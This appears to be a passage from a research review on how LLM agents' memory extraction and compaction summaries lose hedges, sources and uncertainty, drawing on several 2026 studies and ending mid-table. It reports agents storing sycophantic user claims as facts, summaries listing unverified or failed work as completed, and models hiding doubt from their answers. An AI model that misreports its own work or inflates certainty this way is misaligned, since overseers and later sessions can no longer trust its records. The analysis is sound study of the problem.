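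Extraction handles a change of mind when both statements occur in the same conversation. Kwon wrote sessions in which a user mentions Alice's promotion and later reports that it was revoked. Both products stored the revocation, and LangMem's entry also recorded the brief promotion. When Kwon left out the revocation, both products stored the promotion in all four sessions without marking it as possibly out of date. An agent that suspects the cache and rules it out an hour later in the same session might therefore get an accurate note. If it rules the cache out in a different session, the first note could remain unchanged.

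Kwon also checked whether the search step could be losing the hedges. In the embeddings mem0 used, sentences with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" were about as close to the flat claim as a confident paraphrase was (similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, against 0.90 for the paraphrase). A simple classifier still separated hedged from flat sentences perfectly, so the embeddings keep the hedge and the loss occurs when the model rewrites the text. But if a store holds both versions of a claim, similarity search doesn't favor the hedged one.

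Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, wrote every scenario by hand. The paper does not estimate how often these products lose a source or a hedge in ordinary use.

### Hearsay and business email

*FACTWASH* gives a partial estimate of this kind, using a set of memory entries that Kwon had labelled blind. The paper is named after a failure in which an entry keeps a claim but loses who said it, how sure they were or when it held. This failure made up 55 per cent of the bad entries from conversational hearsay and 7 per cent of those from business email.

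These percentages are shares of the bad entries, not of all entries. One labelled set had 65 clean entries and 29 bad ones, 27 of which contained material that the model had invented or inferred. The other two are 7 per cent of the bad entries, so this appears to be the email set. If so, about two of the 94 email entries lost their source, doubt or date, and the extracting model added things far more often than it dropped a qualification. The 55 per cent for hearsay likewise shows which fault was most common among the bad entries, not how often entries were bad.

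The gap between the two kinds of text probably reflects how many hedges each had to begin with, since business email may contain few rumours or guesses. Much of an agent's working text is tentative, as hearsay is, although the doubt is the agent's own.

### Agents that decide what to save

Extraction in mem0 and LangMem is a separate step with its own prompt. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, instead studied two complete agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which can save material during a conversation to a user profile, a memory file or a reusable skill (a stored procedure for later tasks). They examined whether sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user believes, gets written into these files.

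The researchers built 1,600 tasks from 100 claims, half from users' accounts of social conflicts and half from personal preferences and facts. In each task, a simulated user raises the claim over five turns without explicitly asking the agent to save anything. The researchers then compare the agent's files with a clean copy.

A language model read the conversation and the saved files and labeled what had become of the claim. It chose "preference" if a passing opinion had become a stable trait of the user, "fact" if an assertion had become background knowledge, and "procedure" if the claim had become a reusable rule or workflow. It chose "none" if the agent had not saved the claim or had saved it as a limited note with a clear source. Mao and colleagues call any label except "none" status promotion. A separate label, attribution removal, covers an entry that drops the claim's source, its uncertainty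 or its framing as something the user said. A lost hedge would count as attribution removal, but the label does not distinguish it from a lost source.

In the first version of the paper, which covers twelve models, the annotator found status promotion in 51.4 per cent of runs and attribution removal in 33.1 per cent. In the revised version, which covers sixteen models, the figures are 38.8 and 25.0 per cent. If the original twelve models had kept their rates, the four new ones would have had to promote a claim in only about 1 per cent of runs. The annotation probably changed too, and the lower figures are safer to use.

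Both pairs of figures are shares of all labelled runs, including those where the agent saved nothing, and are hard to convert into a share of saved claims. In the first version, an automatic detector found a saved claim in about 47 per cent of runs on average, fewer than the annotator labelled as promoting it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ because they are separate readings of the same files. Either the detector missed some paraphrased entries or the annotator was too ready to label a promotion. The paper's human check covers the scores for the agents' later answers, not these labels.

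The definition of promotion also covers more than the loss of doubt. In a quarter of the tasks, the user presents the claim as part of a repeatable way of working. Under the annotator's instructions, saving that claim as a procedure counts as a promotion, even though the user gave it the same role.

The user's framing of a claim had a large effect on whether the agents saved it. In the twelve-model version, Hermes-Agent saved 28 per cent of claims presented as a personal opinion, 66 per cent of those presented as a workflow and 85 per cent of those presented as a signed note to remember. OpenClaw saved 8 per cent of the opinions and 89 per cent of the workflows. Repetition mattered less. Hermes-Agent saved 54.5 to 57.2 per cent of claims whether the user stated them all at once, built them up gradually or held them back until the last turn, and OpenClaw saved 32.8 to 39.5 per cent.

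This suggests that the form of an agent's own guess may matter as much as its content. An agent may never save a passing remark like "the cache is probably stale", while "when the build fails, clear the cache" contains no hedge and looks ready for a skill file. However, Mao and colleagues varied the user's framing and did not test how agents treat their own remarks.

The agent's reply to the user also correlated closely with the result. When the agent agreed to remember or apply the claim, the annotator found status promotion in 82.0 per cent of runs and attribution removal in 58.3 per cent. The agreement may not have caused these changes, because claims that the agent tends to agree with may also be ones it tends to save.

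### The same claim from two sources

Mao and colleagues did not include a version of each claim that the agent could correctly store as a fact. Zhan and colleagues do so in their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench. They start with 50 customer-service conversations involving airlines, shops and telecom companies, 30 from an existing agent benchmark and 20 from a synthetic dataset. They add a short exchange to each conversation to introduce a made-up claim. In one version, the user states the claim directly. In the other, the claim comes from a source that does not speak for the user, and the user never adopts it.

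In one pair of otherwise identical conversations, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first, the user also says their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the user doesn't mention a city, but the result of the policy lookup includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. The memory "The user's home city is Asterhaven" is correct for the first conversation but overstates the evidence in the second. Zhan and colleagues call this error authority collapse. An entry is "upgraded" if it presents a third-party claim like this as the user's own fact, preference, decision or rule.

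Zhan and colleagues paired each of the 50 conversations with seven kinds of source, giving 350 pairs. They ran every pair through all 49 combinations of seven memory-writing prompts and seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna, without knowing which model had written the entries, judged whether each memory list left out the claim, kept it with its limits or upgraded it.

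At least one upgrade occurred in 48 of the 49 pairings of prompt and model. The exception was the classic mem0 prompt with GPT-5.5, which stored none of the 350 claims that came from a non-user source. On average across the pairings, the models upgraded 17.8 per cent of these claims, stored 8.2 per cent with their limits intact and left out the other 74.0 per cent. They therefore upgraded about two thirds of the claims they stored. They stored 61.5 per cent of claims that the user had stated directly, compared with 26.0 per cent of those from other sources, so the source did affect what they stored.

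The next table breaks this down by prompt, as percentages of the claims from non-user sources. The last column is calculated from the counts Zhan and colleagues give for each model. The researchers wrote the "mem0-inspired" prompt themselves, and it includes an instruction to leave out information about sources. The "minimal" prompt is a control with no special rules about what to store.

| Prompt | Kept | Upgraded, of all claims | Upgraded, of those kept |
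|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0-inspired | 17.1 | 16.4 | 95.7 |
| Mem0 classic | 8.0 | 7.6 | 94.9 |
| Minimal | 25.3 | 21.6 | 85.3 |
| Letta | 30.2 | 22.0 | 72.7 |
| Graphiti | 33.2 | 24.0 | 72.1 |
| Mem0 additive | 34.2 | 17.1 | 50.1 |
| LangMem | 33.9 | 16.0 | 47.3 |

The two prompts with instructions about qualifiers or caveats did best on the claims they kept, but models following them still upgraded about half of those claims. The mem0-inspired and LangMem prompts have nearly the same rate over all claims. However, an agent reading an entry made with the mem0-inspired prompt would almost never learn that the claim came from somebody else, while with the LangMem prompt it would learn this about half the time.

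Zhan and colleagues tested shortened, adapted versions of the products' prompts rather than the products themselves, which may merge or filter entries afterwards. The judging appears stable. A second and third model re-examined 8,686 cases, chosen partly for being difficult, and majority voting moved the overall upgrade rate only from 17.8 to 18.0 per cent. However, all three judges were language models, and each pairing was run only once.

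### Losing the source and losing the hedge

Authority collapse is mainly about sources. "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven" contains no hedge in the ordinary sense, and the report may well be right. The upgraded entry is wrong because it doesn't show whether the user ever said so. An agent could then update the user's address based on a stray line in a lookup result.

A hedge expresses how likely a claim is, and an entry can lose its hedge but keep its attribution, or the reverse. In second-hand remarks, a phrase such as "someone said" often both names a source and implies doubt, so software that strips the phrase removes both. This is one reason Kwon treats lost attribution as a stand-in for lost doubt. An agent's own reasoning more often expresses doubt separately, in words such as "probably" and "I have not checked". A memory product that labeled every entry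 with its author could still turn all of the agent's guesses into firm conclusions.

AuthMem-Bench cannot show how often hedges are lost, because its judge accepts an entry as preserved if it keeps any one of the source, the wording of a report or suggestion, or enough uncertainty to stop it reading as the user's own fact.

### An assistant's suggestion stored as the user's decision

One of the benchmark's seven source types is closer to an agent's own reasoning than anything else in these studies. In this type, the assistant proposes a lasting choice that only the user can make, and the user neither accepts nor repeats it. The memory should therefore record a suggestion at most. In the running example, the agent might propose clearing the cache before every build, and the user might move on without answering. An entry that turned this suggestion into a preference would be "The user wants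 the cache cleared before every build".

Across all 49 pairings, the models turned the assistant's suggestion into the user's decision in 318 of 2,450 cases (13.0 per cent). They kept the suggestion in some form in 27.4 per cent of cases, so 47.4 per cent of the kept suggestions became decisions, though the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 32.0 to 60.2. This share is lower than for most other sources. For third-party reports about the user, for example, the models upgraded 39.1 per cent of all cases and 71.5 per cent of those they kept.

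The comparison suggests that models keep track of what the assistant said somewhat better than what a report or document said. The extracting model sees a clear label on each message, and an assistant's suggestion is a familiar kind of text. Still, even though the user had said nothing, the model credited the user with a decision in roughly half of the entries that kept the suggestion.

The benchmark did not directly test whether a tentative diagnosis loses its hedge. The assistant's suggestions were proposals about what to do, and the judge assessed who had decided, not how sure anyone was. The assistant also made its suggestions openly in the conversation, and none of these studies gave an agent's private reasoning to the extracting model. A direct test would have the assistant guess at the cause of a fault, with the hedge as the only difference between the paired histories.

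### Why the rates run from zero to 100 per cent

The studies agree that extraction often strips qualifications, but their figures are not estimates of one quantity.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Counted over | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note, mem0 and LangMem | Claim stored with no word pointing to a source | All planted notes | 100% |
| Planted note, verbatim store | The same | All planted notes | 0% |
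| Zep, claims with "probably" | Flat fact stored | Twelve people | 0% |
| Zep, claims with "rumor has it" | Flat fact stored | Twelve people | 92% |
| Entries from conversational hearsay | Source, doubt or date lost | Bad entries only | 55% |
| Entries from business email | Source, doubt or date lost | Bad entries only | 7% |
| Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw | Claim saved as preference, fact or procedure | All annotated runs | 51.4%, revised to 38.8% |
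| AuthMem-Bench | Claim stored as the user's own | All claims from non-user sources | 17.8% |
| AuthMem-Bench | Claim stored as the user's own | Only those claims that were kept | 68.5% |

A large part of the spread comes from differences in the denominator. If a model leaves a claim out, it can't strip the claim's hedge, so a system that drops many claims scores well on any rate that counts every case. When Zhan and colleagues forced models to keep the claim, upgrades under the minimal prompt rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent of cases. A developer estimating how many misleading entries will build up needs the rate over all claims, while an agent reading an entry already in its memory needs the rate among kept claims.

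The tests also differ in how likely a system is to store the claim at all. Kwon's extractor received a single short message that opened by asking for a record, which almost any system would store. In AuthMem-Bench, the extractor had to pick at most 16 entries from a long service conversation, and most models skipped the claim, which was a side remark. An agent's diagnosis of a failed build probably falls between the two, since it is central to the task but nobody has asked for it to be saved.

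GPT-5.5 upgraded 5.2 per cent of all the claims in AuthMem-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 30.4 per cent, mostly because Gemini stored more of them. Among the claims each model kept, the rates were closer, at 47 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 77 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhan and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the variation between pairings. The model accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in the overall upgrade rate, but the prompt accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in how often a claim survived with its limits intact. Switching models may therefore mostly change how many notes an agent writes, while changing the extraction prompt does more to determine whether those notes keep their qualifications.

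## Records of agents that summarise their own work

In the tests of memory software, the claims that lost their qualifications came from users, documents or an assistant's open suggestions. When a coding agent compacts its history, the model is mostly rewriting the agent's own account of what it tried, what it concluded and what it meant to do next. Evidence from compaction is the closest available to the cache note, but it is limited. Most of it comes from a single analysis of one summariser, and the rest is case reports and prompts whose effect on hedges nobody has measured.

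### What the prompts ask for

A summariser is more likely to keep an agent's doubts if its instructions ask for them. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 ask for decisions or next steps. Eighteen ask for the decisions made so far, and 17 ask for the remaining work, as Codex's prompt does with "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". Nine of the 18 prompts that ask for decisions don't ask for the reasons behind them.

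Min and Chen sorted the requests into observed facts, decisions, plans and the user's goals. They had no category for how sure the agent was, so the survey doesn't show how many prompts include an instruction to preserve doubt. It does show that the guess about the cache would probably end up under "next steps" as the instruction "clear the cache and rebuild". An instruction has no natural place for "probably", and a later reader can't tell whether the agent wrote it after three tests or after none.

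Asking for next steps can also introduce claims that the agent never made. Min and Chen describe each compaction as a reasoning step in which the summarising model works out afresh where the task stands and where it should go. A paraphrase that drops "probably" at least starts from a claim in the source, whereas a summariser that has to supply a plan may write one that appears nowhere in the history.

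### Entries without a source

To find out how often this happens, Min and Chen ran 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through code. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent and wrote the summaries using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries under five fixed headings. An entry counted as supported if its content came from something an app returned or from the previous summary. Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, scored each entry, and Min and Chen treated entries scoring below 0.5 as unsupported.

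| Heading | Entries | Without a source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9 |

Entries that copy an observation nearly always have a source, while entries about what to do next mostly lack one. The method partly explains the figure for pending requests. OpenClaw puts the user's task at the top of that heading in every summary, and Min and Chen don't count the task as a source, because the agent can still read it after compaction. With 667 summaries and 1,384 pending requests, nearly half of these entries could be the task itself. It is also odd to check to-dos for a source, since no app reports what the agent ought to do next. Decisions are the nearest match to the cache note, and about a fifth of those had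 no source.

All these shares are upper bounds, because Jev tends to miss sources that exist. Min and Chen checked it on 300 decisions and to-dos that language-model annotators had labelled, with the researchers settling disagreements. Jev recognised only 64.2 per cent of the entries that had a source. The accuracy figures they give for each group imply that the annotators found no source for about 53 of 298 entries, or 18 per cent, while Jev would have flagged around 45 per cent of the same sample as unsourced. By Jev's scores, 38.7 per cent of all decisions and to-dos lacked a source, but the true share could be less than half of that.

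The measure can also count a guess as having a source. Jev's question was whether an entry contained information from an environment output, such as a value or a result. The note "build fails because of the cache" might pass because the agent saw the build fail, even though the cause is a guess. Min and Chen acknowledge that an entry can cite a real observation, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still count as having a source.

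An entry can be correct even if it has no source. In the labelled sample, 90.6 per cent of unsupported entries were correct, against 92.2 per cent of supported ones. An entry counted as correct if following it would violate none of the task's checks. Only 24 entries in the sample were incorrect, too few to rule out a modest difference. Still, most of what the summariser added was harmless or useful, as one would expect from a competent model's guesses.

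### Fresh inferences at every compaction

Min and Chen found that most unsupported entries disappear from the notes quickly. Only 20.5 per cent of unsupported decisions and to-dos survived to the next summary, and 5.3 per cent survived three summaries. Supported ones also disappeared quickly, with 22.6 per cent surviving to the next summary and 10.1 per cent surviving three.

However, the average number of unsupported decisions and to-dos per summary hardly fell, from 4.3 in the first summary of a run to 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones. These are new each time, since an entry carried over from the previous summary counts as supported. The true number is perhaps fewer than two per summary if Jev overcounts as much as the labelled sample suggests.

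OpenClaw's prompt encourages this turnover by instructing the model to distil the previous summary again and prune stale or superseded details instead of copying them. To-dos also drop off the list when the agent completes them. The quick disappearance of entries is therefore not evidence that the summariser identified the unsupported ones.

These persistence figures can't show whether a hedge is gradually lost, for two reasons. Min and Chen matched entries between summaries by their text, accepting a character similarity of 0.9 or more, and nine in ten of the matches were exact. A guess that the summariser substantially reworded would count as gone, even if its content remained in firmer language. The previous summary also counts as a source. If the first summary in a long session attributes a failed build to the cache and the second repeats the claim, the claim has a source, although the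 agent has tested nothing in between.

That rule helps explain why the unsupported share of decisions and to-dos fell from 54.9 per cent in first summaries to 39.6 per cent in second ones and 29.6 per cent after that. Later notes look better supported partly because earlier notes count as support for them. The rule suits Min and Chen's purpose of deciding which entries to delete at each compaction, but a study of how a guess comes to be stated as fact over repeated rewrites would have to trace each claim back to the original evidence.

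### Failures that follow a summary entry

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine from a scenario whose reference solution compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. For each of the other 35, language-model annotators identified the action that broke the task. In 29 of them, that action followed a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any environment output, three contradicted an output, and four were supported.

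The 35 failures are not independent, because they come from ten scenarios, and one scenario accounts for nine of them. Counting each combination of scenario and failure pattern once gives 15 of 19. Two separate rounds of annotation agreed in every run on whether the failing action followed an entry.

In the most common pattern, found in 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the user's instruction. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed a to-do to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In another of Min and Chen's examples, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary recorded a decision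 to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. It failed in two of three runs but got the task right in the third, even with the same entry in its notes.

In both examples, the summariser had to interpret an instruction and stored its interpretation as if it were settled. A hedge such as "the user may want the line removed" would have given the agent a reason to reread the instruction, which stays in view. But neither example shows the loss of a hedge, because there is no sign that the agent had ever expressed one.

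Six other runs are more like the cache note, in that the summary carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete. Min and Chen don't report whether the agent had sounded unsure about those choices when it made them. The remaining eight involved requests the user never made, such as reporting a transaction number after a refund, or values that differed from what the app had returned.

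Compaction did not necessarily cause all 29 of the 35 failures, because some of these tasks would have gone wrong anyway. Agents also follow summary entries when they succeed, and the tracing covered only failed runs. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 15.9 per cent of runs with its full history and 23.2 per cent with OpenClaw's compaction. This suggests that compaction caused about a third of the failures in the compacted runs, including any due to omitted information. The tests triggered compaction at about 4,000 tokens so that it would happen within short tasks. Real sessions compact far less often but condense far more text at once.

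On longer tasks, the harm from lost hedges may be hard to detect. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods using four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three benchmarks of long tasks. No method consistently beat the default, in which the agent summarises its own work. Saving the full earlier context to a file didn't consistently help either. If lost doubts and details often caused long tasks to fail, access to the original text should have prevented some of those failures. However, an agent has to suspect its summary before it checks the file, and it has little reason to doubt a claim stated without a hedge. As the title suggests, these benchmarks may also be unusually easy to complete with a compacted context.

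### Status that drops out of the record

A hedge, an exit code or a list of candidates still to check can each show that something in a record is unfinished, and a summariser can lose any of them.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a Claude Code session from July 2026 in which a script sent a series of queries to an online service. The first two, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal. Then a time limit killed the script before it had saved anything. The compaction summary still listed A1 and A2 as completed, along with the values they had returned. That session ran on Opus 4.7. A new session on Opus 4.6 read the summary and treated both results as confirmed, as did the author in a separate chat. When the author opened the output file, it contained only 11 failed attempts. These presumably came from another run, since the killed script had saved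 nothing, but the account leaves this unclear.

The agent was right that A1 and A2 had returned results, but the summary left out the exit code, 143, which showed that the process had died. Although the terminal output contained no verbal hedge, the exit code qualified the claim and, like "I have not checked", was separate from it. The paper calls this a confusion between observing a result and storing it durably.

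The evidence is one incident. The paper adds three more from the same user over the same two days and describes all four as structurally identical, but the other three resemble the first less closely than that. In one, a database synchronisation had been failing silently for 20 days, and the model reported the system as working because no error had appeared in its context. That mistake came from missing information, not from a summary that had altered it. The paper also calls the failure reproducible without reporting a repetition of the main case, and it concedes that Anthropic doesn't document compaction in enough detail to show why the failure happened.

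*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from real agent traces. In one, an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly verified Tom and had not yet verified Declan or Brian. The summary left out Tom, the correct answer, and listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. The agent moved on to Declan and never returned to Tom.

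This is almost the reverse of certainty inflation. The summary labelled Declan and Brian accurately, so a check for missing hedges would have passed it. But it left out the best-supported candidate, and the agent could no longer see that the remaining two were weaker. In the other two examples, one summary widened a request to remove a function from one file into a request to remove it everywhere, and the other replaced a person the agent had identified with somebody else.

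Chen and colleagues attribute roughly 90 per cent of the compaction failures in their workloads to omissions. Min and Chen instead traced failures mainly to things the summariser had added or reworded. The difference comes partly from the agents, because Chen and colleagues used two open models, one small, on web research and coding. It may also come partly from the method. An agent that starts checking Declan is following an entry in its summary, so an annotator who asks only whether the fatal action followed an entry could blame that entry and miss the omission of Tom. Both kinds of loss matter for an agent's own guesses, because the cache note would mislead the next session if it dropped "probably" or left out a rival cause.

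Many agents also write notes at the end of a session, without any compaction. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen agent roles, each with a notes file that it reads at the start of every session and updates at the end. In one role, an outdated line from the notes resurfaced three times as a confident wrong answer during the session in which the team emptied the file. Each time, checking the original source corrected the error. The line may well have been true when the agent wrote it, so the note was stale but not necessarily overstated.

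The report offers an explanation for poor notes that would also apply to lost hedges. An agent writes its closing note when its context is fullest, often beyond 300,000 tokens in this business, and so perhaps when it is worst at judging what matters. The business treats this as a working theory, but points out that the agent also knows the most about the session by then. Nobody has separated the two effects.

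### Instructions that remove the signs of inference

Prompts sometimes tell a model to write in a way that removes the signs that a claim was inferred. The clearest example is in *Use and Disuse*, where Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Hippocam, an agent they built that condenses its own history as it works. The original messages behind each summary stay in storage, and the agent can retrieve them with a recall tool.

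When the agent finishes a sub-goal, the model is prompted to condense the work on it. It should keep conclusions that the agent explicitly stated, quote the supporting material word for word with its source, and draw no conclusions of its own. Later, a merging prompt is used to condense older stretches of work again and divide them into narrative (what the agent did) and knowledge (what turned out to be true). The model must phrase each piece of knowledge as a statement about the thing itself and leave out how the agent learned it.

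If the first summary contains "I suspected the cache, but I did not check", the rule for knowledge excludes both halves of the sentence because they are about the agent. The shortest remaining statement about the build is "The build fails because of the cache", though the rule would also permit "The cache may cause the build failure". The rule therefore excludes only hedges that report what the agent did or thought. Agents often hedge this way, since "I think" and "I have not checked" are natural things to write while working.

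Other rules make the loss harder to repair. The prompt has the model split a cause, its effect and its remedy into separate items. It also states that knowledge from earlier merges has passed its test and "is not judged again". The test is whether something is worth remembering, not whether it is true. A later statement may still revise an old item, but the prompt contains no step for rechecking how well the item was supported. The narrative also becomes coarser with every merge, so the account of how the agent came to believe something loses detail before the belief does. Each item is labelled good, bad or neutral, but the prompt explains that this label describes how things turned out, not confidence.

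The agent that reads these notes gets matching instructions in its prompt. It is told that memory is written in prose because a model condensed it, "not because it is less certain than a tool result", and that it should not reopen a source just to confirm something it already holds.

Zeng and colleagues included safeguards. The merging prompt covers only conclusions that the agent had already established, and it forbids new ones. The agent is told to treat new deductions as hypotheses until it has evidence, and to trust a fresh observation over a memory that contradicts it. A model that followed these instructions fully would never store the cache guess as knowledge, because the agent never established it. It is unknown whether models follow them, because Zeng and colleagues tested how well the agent performed and not how sure its notes sounded. The agent matched or beat the best rival on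 seven of eight measures. In ALFWorld it succeeded in 97.8 per cent of tasks, against 78.4 per cent for the same model without memory. Tasks like these give quick feedback, which can expose a false note before it does much damage.

A milder version of the same rule occurs in *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026), which condenses each attempt in a model's reasoning into its outcome. The prompt requires the summary to state the outcome directly and bans openings such as "This block concludes...". That phrase expresses no doubt, but it shows the reader that the statement came from one attempt. The designers of both systems had sensible reasons for cutting such wording, because it takes up space and a fact is easier to reuse without its history. But the cuts can also make claims that were never established read as facts.

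### Doubt in the reasoning and doubt in the answer

Some systems discard an agent's reasoning and summarise only its visible replies, so a doubt that the model leaves out of its reply may never reach the summariser.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni measured how often models leave out such doubts, although with videos instead of notes. Their benchmark, *TRAPSBench* (2026), shows a model short clips of simulated physics in which a wall or an early cut-off makes the outcome impossible to know, so the model should decline to answer. They examined about 100 confident but unfounded answers per model and noted whether the reasoning had contained doubt that the answer left out. The rate was highest, at 24 per cent, for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL. In the rest of the answers they examined from that model, the reasoning contained no doubt for a summary to preserve.

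When Pramono and colleagues told the models to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the main group of video models declined unanswerable questions about 1.9 times as often in the median case, and most lost little accuracy on the answerable ones. Similarly, the finding from memory software was that the extraction prompt strongly affects whether a qualification survives. Models that can express doubt may therefore still need to be told to do so.

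In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong final answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so the hedges carried some information, but not much. Some questions left out what they referred to, and a model that answered one had to assume a meaning. It was wrong 52 per cent of the time. Only 27 of 471 such answers first stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. If agents treat assumptions the same way in their working text, many of their guesses are already unhedged before they are summarised into notes.

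Even the hedges inside a model's reasoning may be poor guides to how sure it is. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, such as how consistently it produced the same step when it tried again. The ratings matched the estimates poorly, and the estimates disagreed with one another. One small reasoning model averaged 0.83 for decisiveness on olympiad mathematics, where it got 62.8 per cent of answers right, and 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it got 6.3 per cent right. Decisiveness and accuracy aren't directly comparable, because a step can be sound while the answer is wrong, but the model's decisiveness fell far less than its accuracy.

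A summary may also contain fewer hedges if it draws mainly on the last few steps of the reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) estimated a model's uncertainty from its internal state as it worked through mathematical and logical problems. Uncertainty fell as the reasoning went on, whether the final answer was right or wrong. This finding is about the model's internal state, not its wording, so it is only a reason to suspect that late steps also contain fewer hedges.

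None of these studies compares the doubt an agent expresses in its working text with the doubt in the note it later stores, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Researchers could easily run this comparison by collecting every hedged diagnosis from an agent's transcript, finding its counterpart in the next compaction summary, and measuring the change in expressed certainty as Belem and colleagues did for research findings. They would need to exclude cases in which the agent had gathered more evidence in between.

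### Following a labelled guess

Some agents can label a guess as a guess. The memory template in *Is this machine playing?* gives the agent one file for events and another for general knowledge. In the knowledge file, the agent can mark an entry as a "fact", meaning a stable truth about its environment, or as a "hypothesis", meaning it is unverified. Under that scheme the cache note would be a hypothesis, and the agent would see the label alongside the claim in its next session.

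A label is harder to lose by accident than a word like "probably", because dropping it breaks the format. But an agent might still relabel a hypothesis as a fact after a real test, after one lucky success, or simply because it has read the entry many times, and the resulting file would look the same in all three cases. No published test seems to follow an agent's own labelled guess across sessions to see which of these happens. The event file would make such a test possible, because the agent must add new events at the end without rewriting or deleting old ones. Researchers could compare each relabelled entry in the knowledge file with the agent's earlier actions recorded in the event file.

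## Whether the loss accumulates over repeated rewrites

An agent on a long task may rewrite its guess about the cache many times, through compaction, memory writes and consolidation. Most of the experiments described so far tested one rewrite, and the loss from one rewrite does not determine the loss after ten. Nearly all the hedges eventually disappear if every rewrite removes a fifth of those that remain, but later rewrites remove few others if the first one removes every hedge that was easy to lose.

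### A two-state model

Suppose that each guess in an agent's notes is either hedged or flat. At every rewrite, a hedged guess turns flat with probability $u$, and a flat one regains a hedge with probability $d$. Let $f_t$ be the share of guesses that are flat after $t$ rewrites, with $f_0 = 0$ because the agent hedged all of them at first. The flat guesses after the next rewrite are those that stayed flat plus those that have just lost their hedge:

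$$f_{t+1} = (1-d)f_t + u(1-f_t) = u + (1-u-d)f_t.$$

This share stops changing when it reaches $u/(u+d)$, and each rewrite multiplies the remaining distance to that value by $1-u-d$. Therefore

$$f_t = \frac{u}{u+d}\left(1-(1-u-d)^t\right).$$

With $u = 0.2$ and $d = 0$, each rewrite removes a fifth of the remaining hedges and restores none. After five rewrites, 67 per cent of the guesses are stated without a hedge, and the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. If $d = 0.3$ instead, each rewrite also restores 30 per cent of the missing hedges, so the share is 39 per cent after five rewrites and never exceeds 40 per cent. The first rewrite removes a fifth of the hedges in both cases, so a test of one rewrite cannot distinguish them.

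The formula treats all hedges as equally easy to lose, which may be wrong. A "probably" beside the verb might survive many rewrites that would drop a separate "I have not checked". Suppose that only a share $g$ of the hedges are fragile, that each fragile hedge disappears with probability $v$ at every rewrite, and that nothing restores it. The flat share is then

$$f_t = g\left(1-(1-v)^t\right),$$

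and the loss stops once the fragile hedges have gone. If 40 per cent of hedges are fragile and half of those remaining disappear each time, the flat share runs 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and 39 per cent over five rewrites.

Setting $u = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$ gives the same figures. The two formulas agree whenever $g = u/(u+d)$ and $v = u+d$. The share of flat notes after each rewrite is therefore not enough to tell whether models keep removing and restoring hedges or remove the fragile ones and stop.

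### Why a lost hedge cannot be recovered from the note

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, describe a system that stores the model's processed form of old context, so that an agent can bring it back without relying on a summary. They motivate it with a short argument. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. Because summarising discards material, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

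$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

A model that has only the summary cannot work out the answer to a later question that depends on the difference between $H_1$ and $H_2$.

A coding agent could write the note "build fails because of the cache" when it only suspects the cache. It could also write that note after clearing the cache, seeing the build succeed, then restoring the old cache and seeing the build fail again. An agent that has only the note cannot tell whether anyone tested the cause. In a real example from Belem and colleagues, a model simplified "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" to "The heart is a normal size", which is also how it might have described a plainly normal heart.

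The argument shows that two histories can share a summary, but they don't have to. A summariser that wrote "confirmed by restoring the old cache" would distinguish them. Chai and colleagues note that a longer summary reduces the risk of losing such details but takes up more of the context window. An agent that can still open the original transcript can also check which history occurred.

The argument also limits how useful a restored hedge is. The note "build fails because of the cache" reads the same whether the agent tested the claim or guessed it, so a model given only the note is equally likely to add "probably" in both cases. A rewrite therefore adds hedges to tested claims with the same probability $d$ that it restores them to guesses.

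Suppose that an agent has tested half of the claims in a set of notes and recorded them without hedges, while the other half are guesses recorded with hedges. The table shows percentages after five rewrites under each version of the model. The last column is the chance that the agent had tested a claim, given that it now appears in the notes without a hedge.

| Version | Guesses now flat | Tested claims still flat | Flat claims that were tested |
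|---|---|---|---|
| One-way loss ($u=0.2$, $d=0$) | 67 | 100 | 60 |
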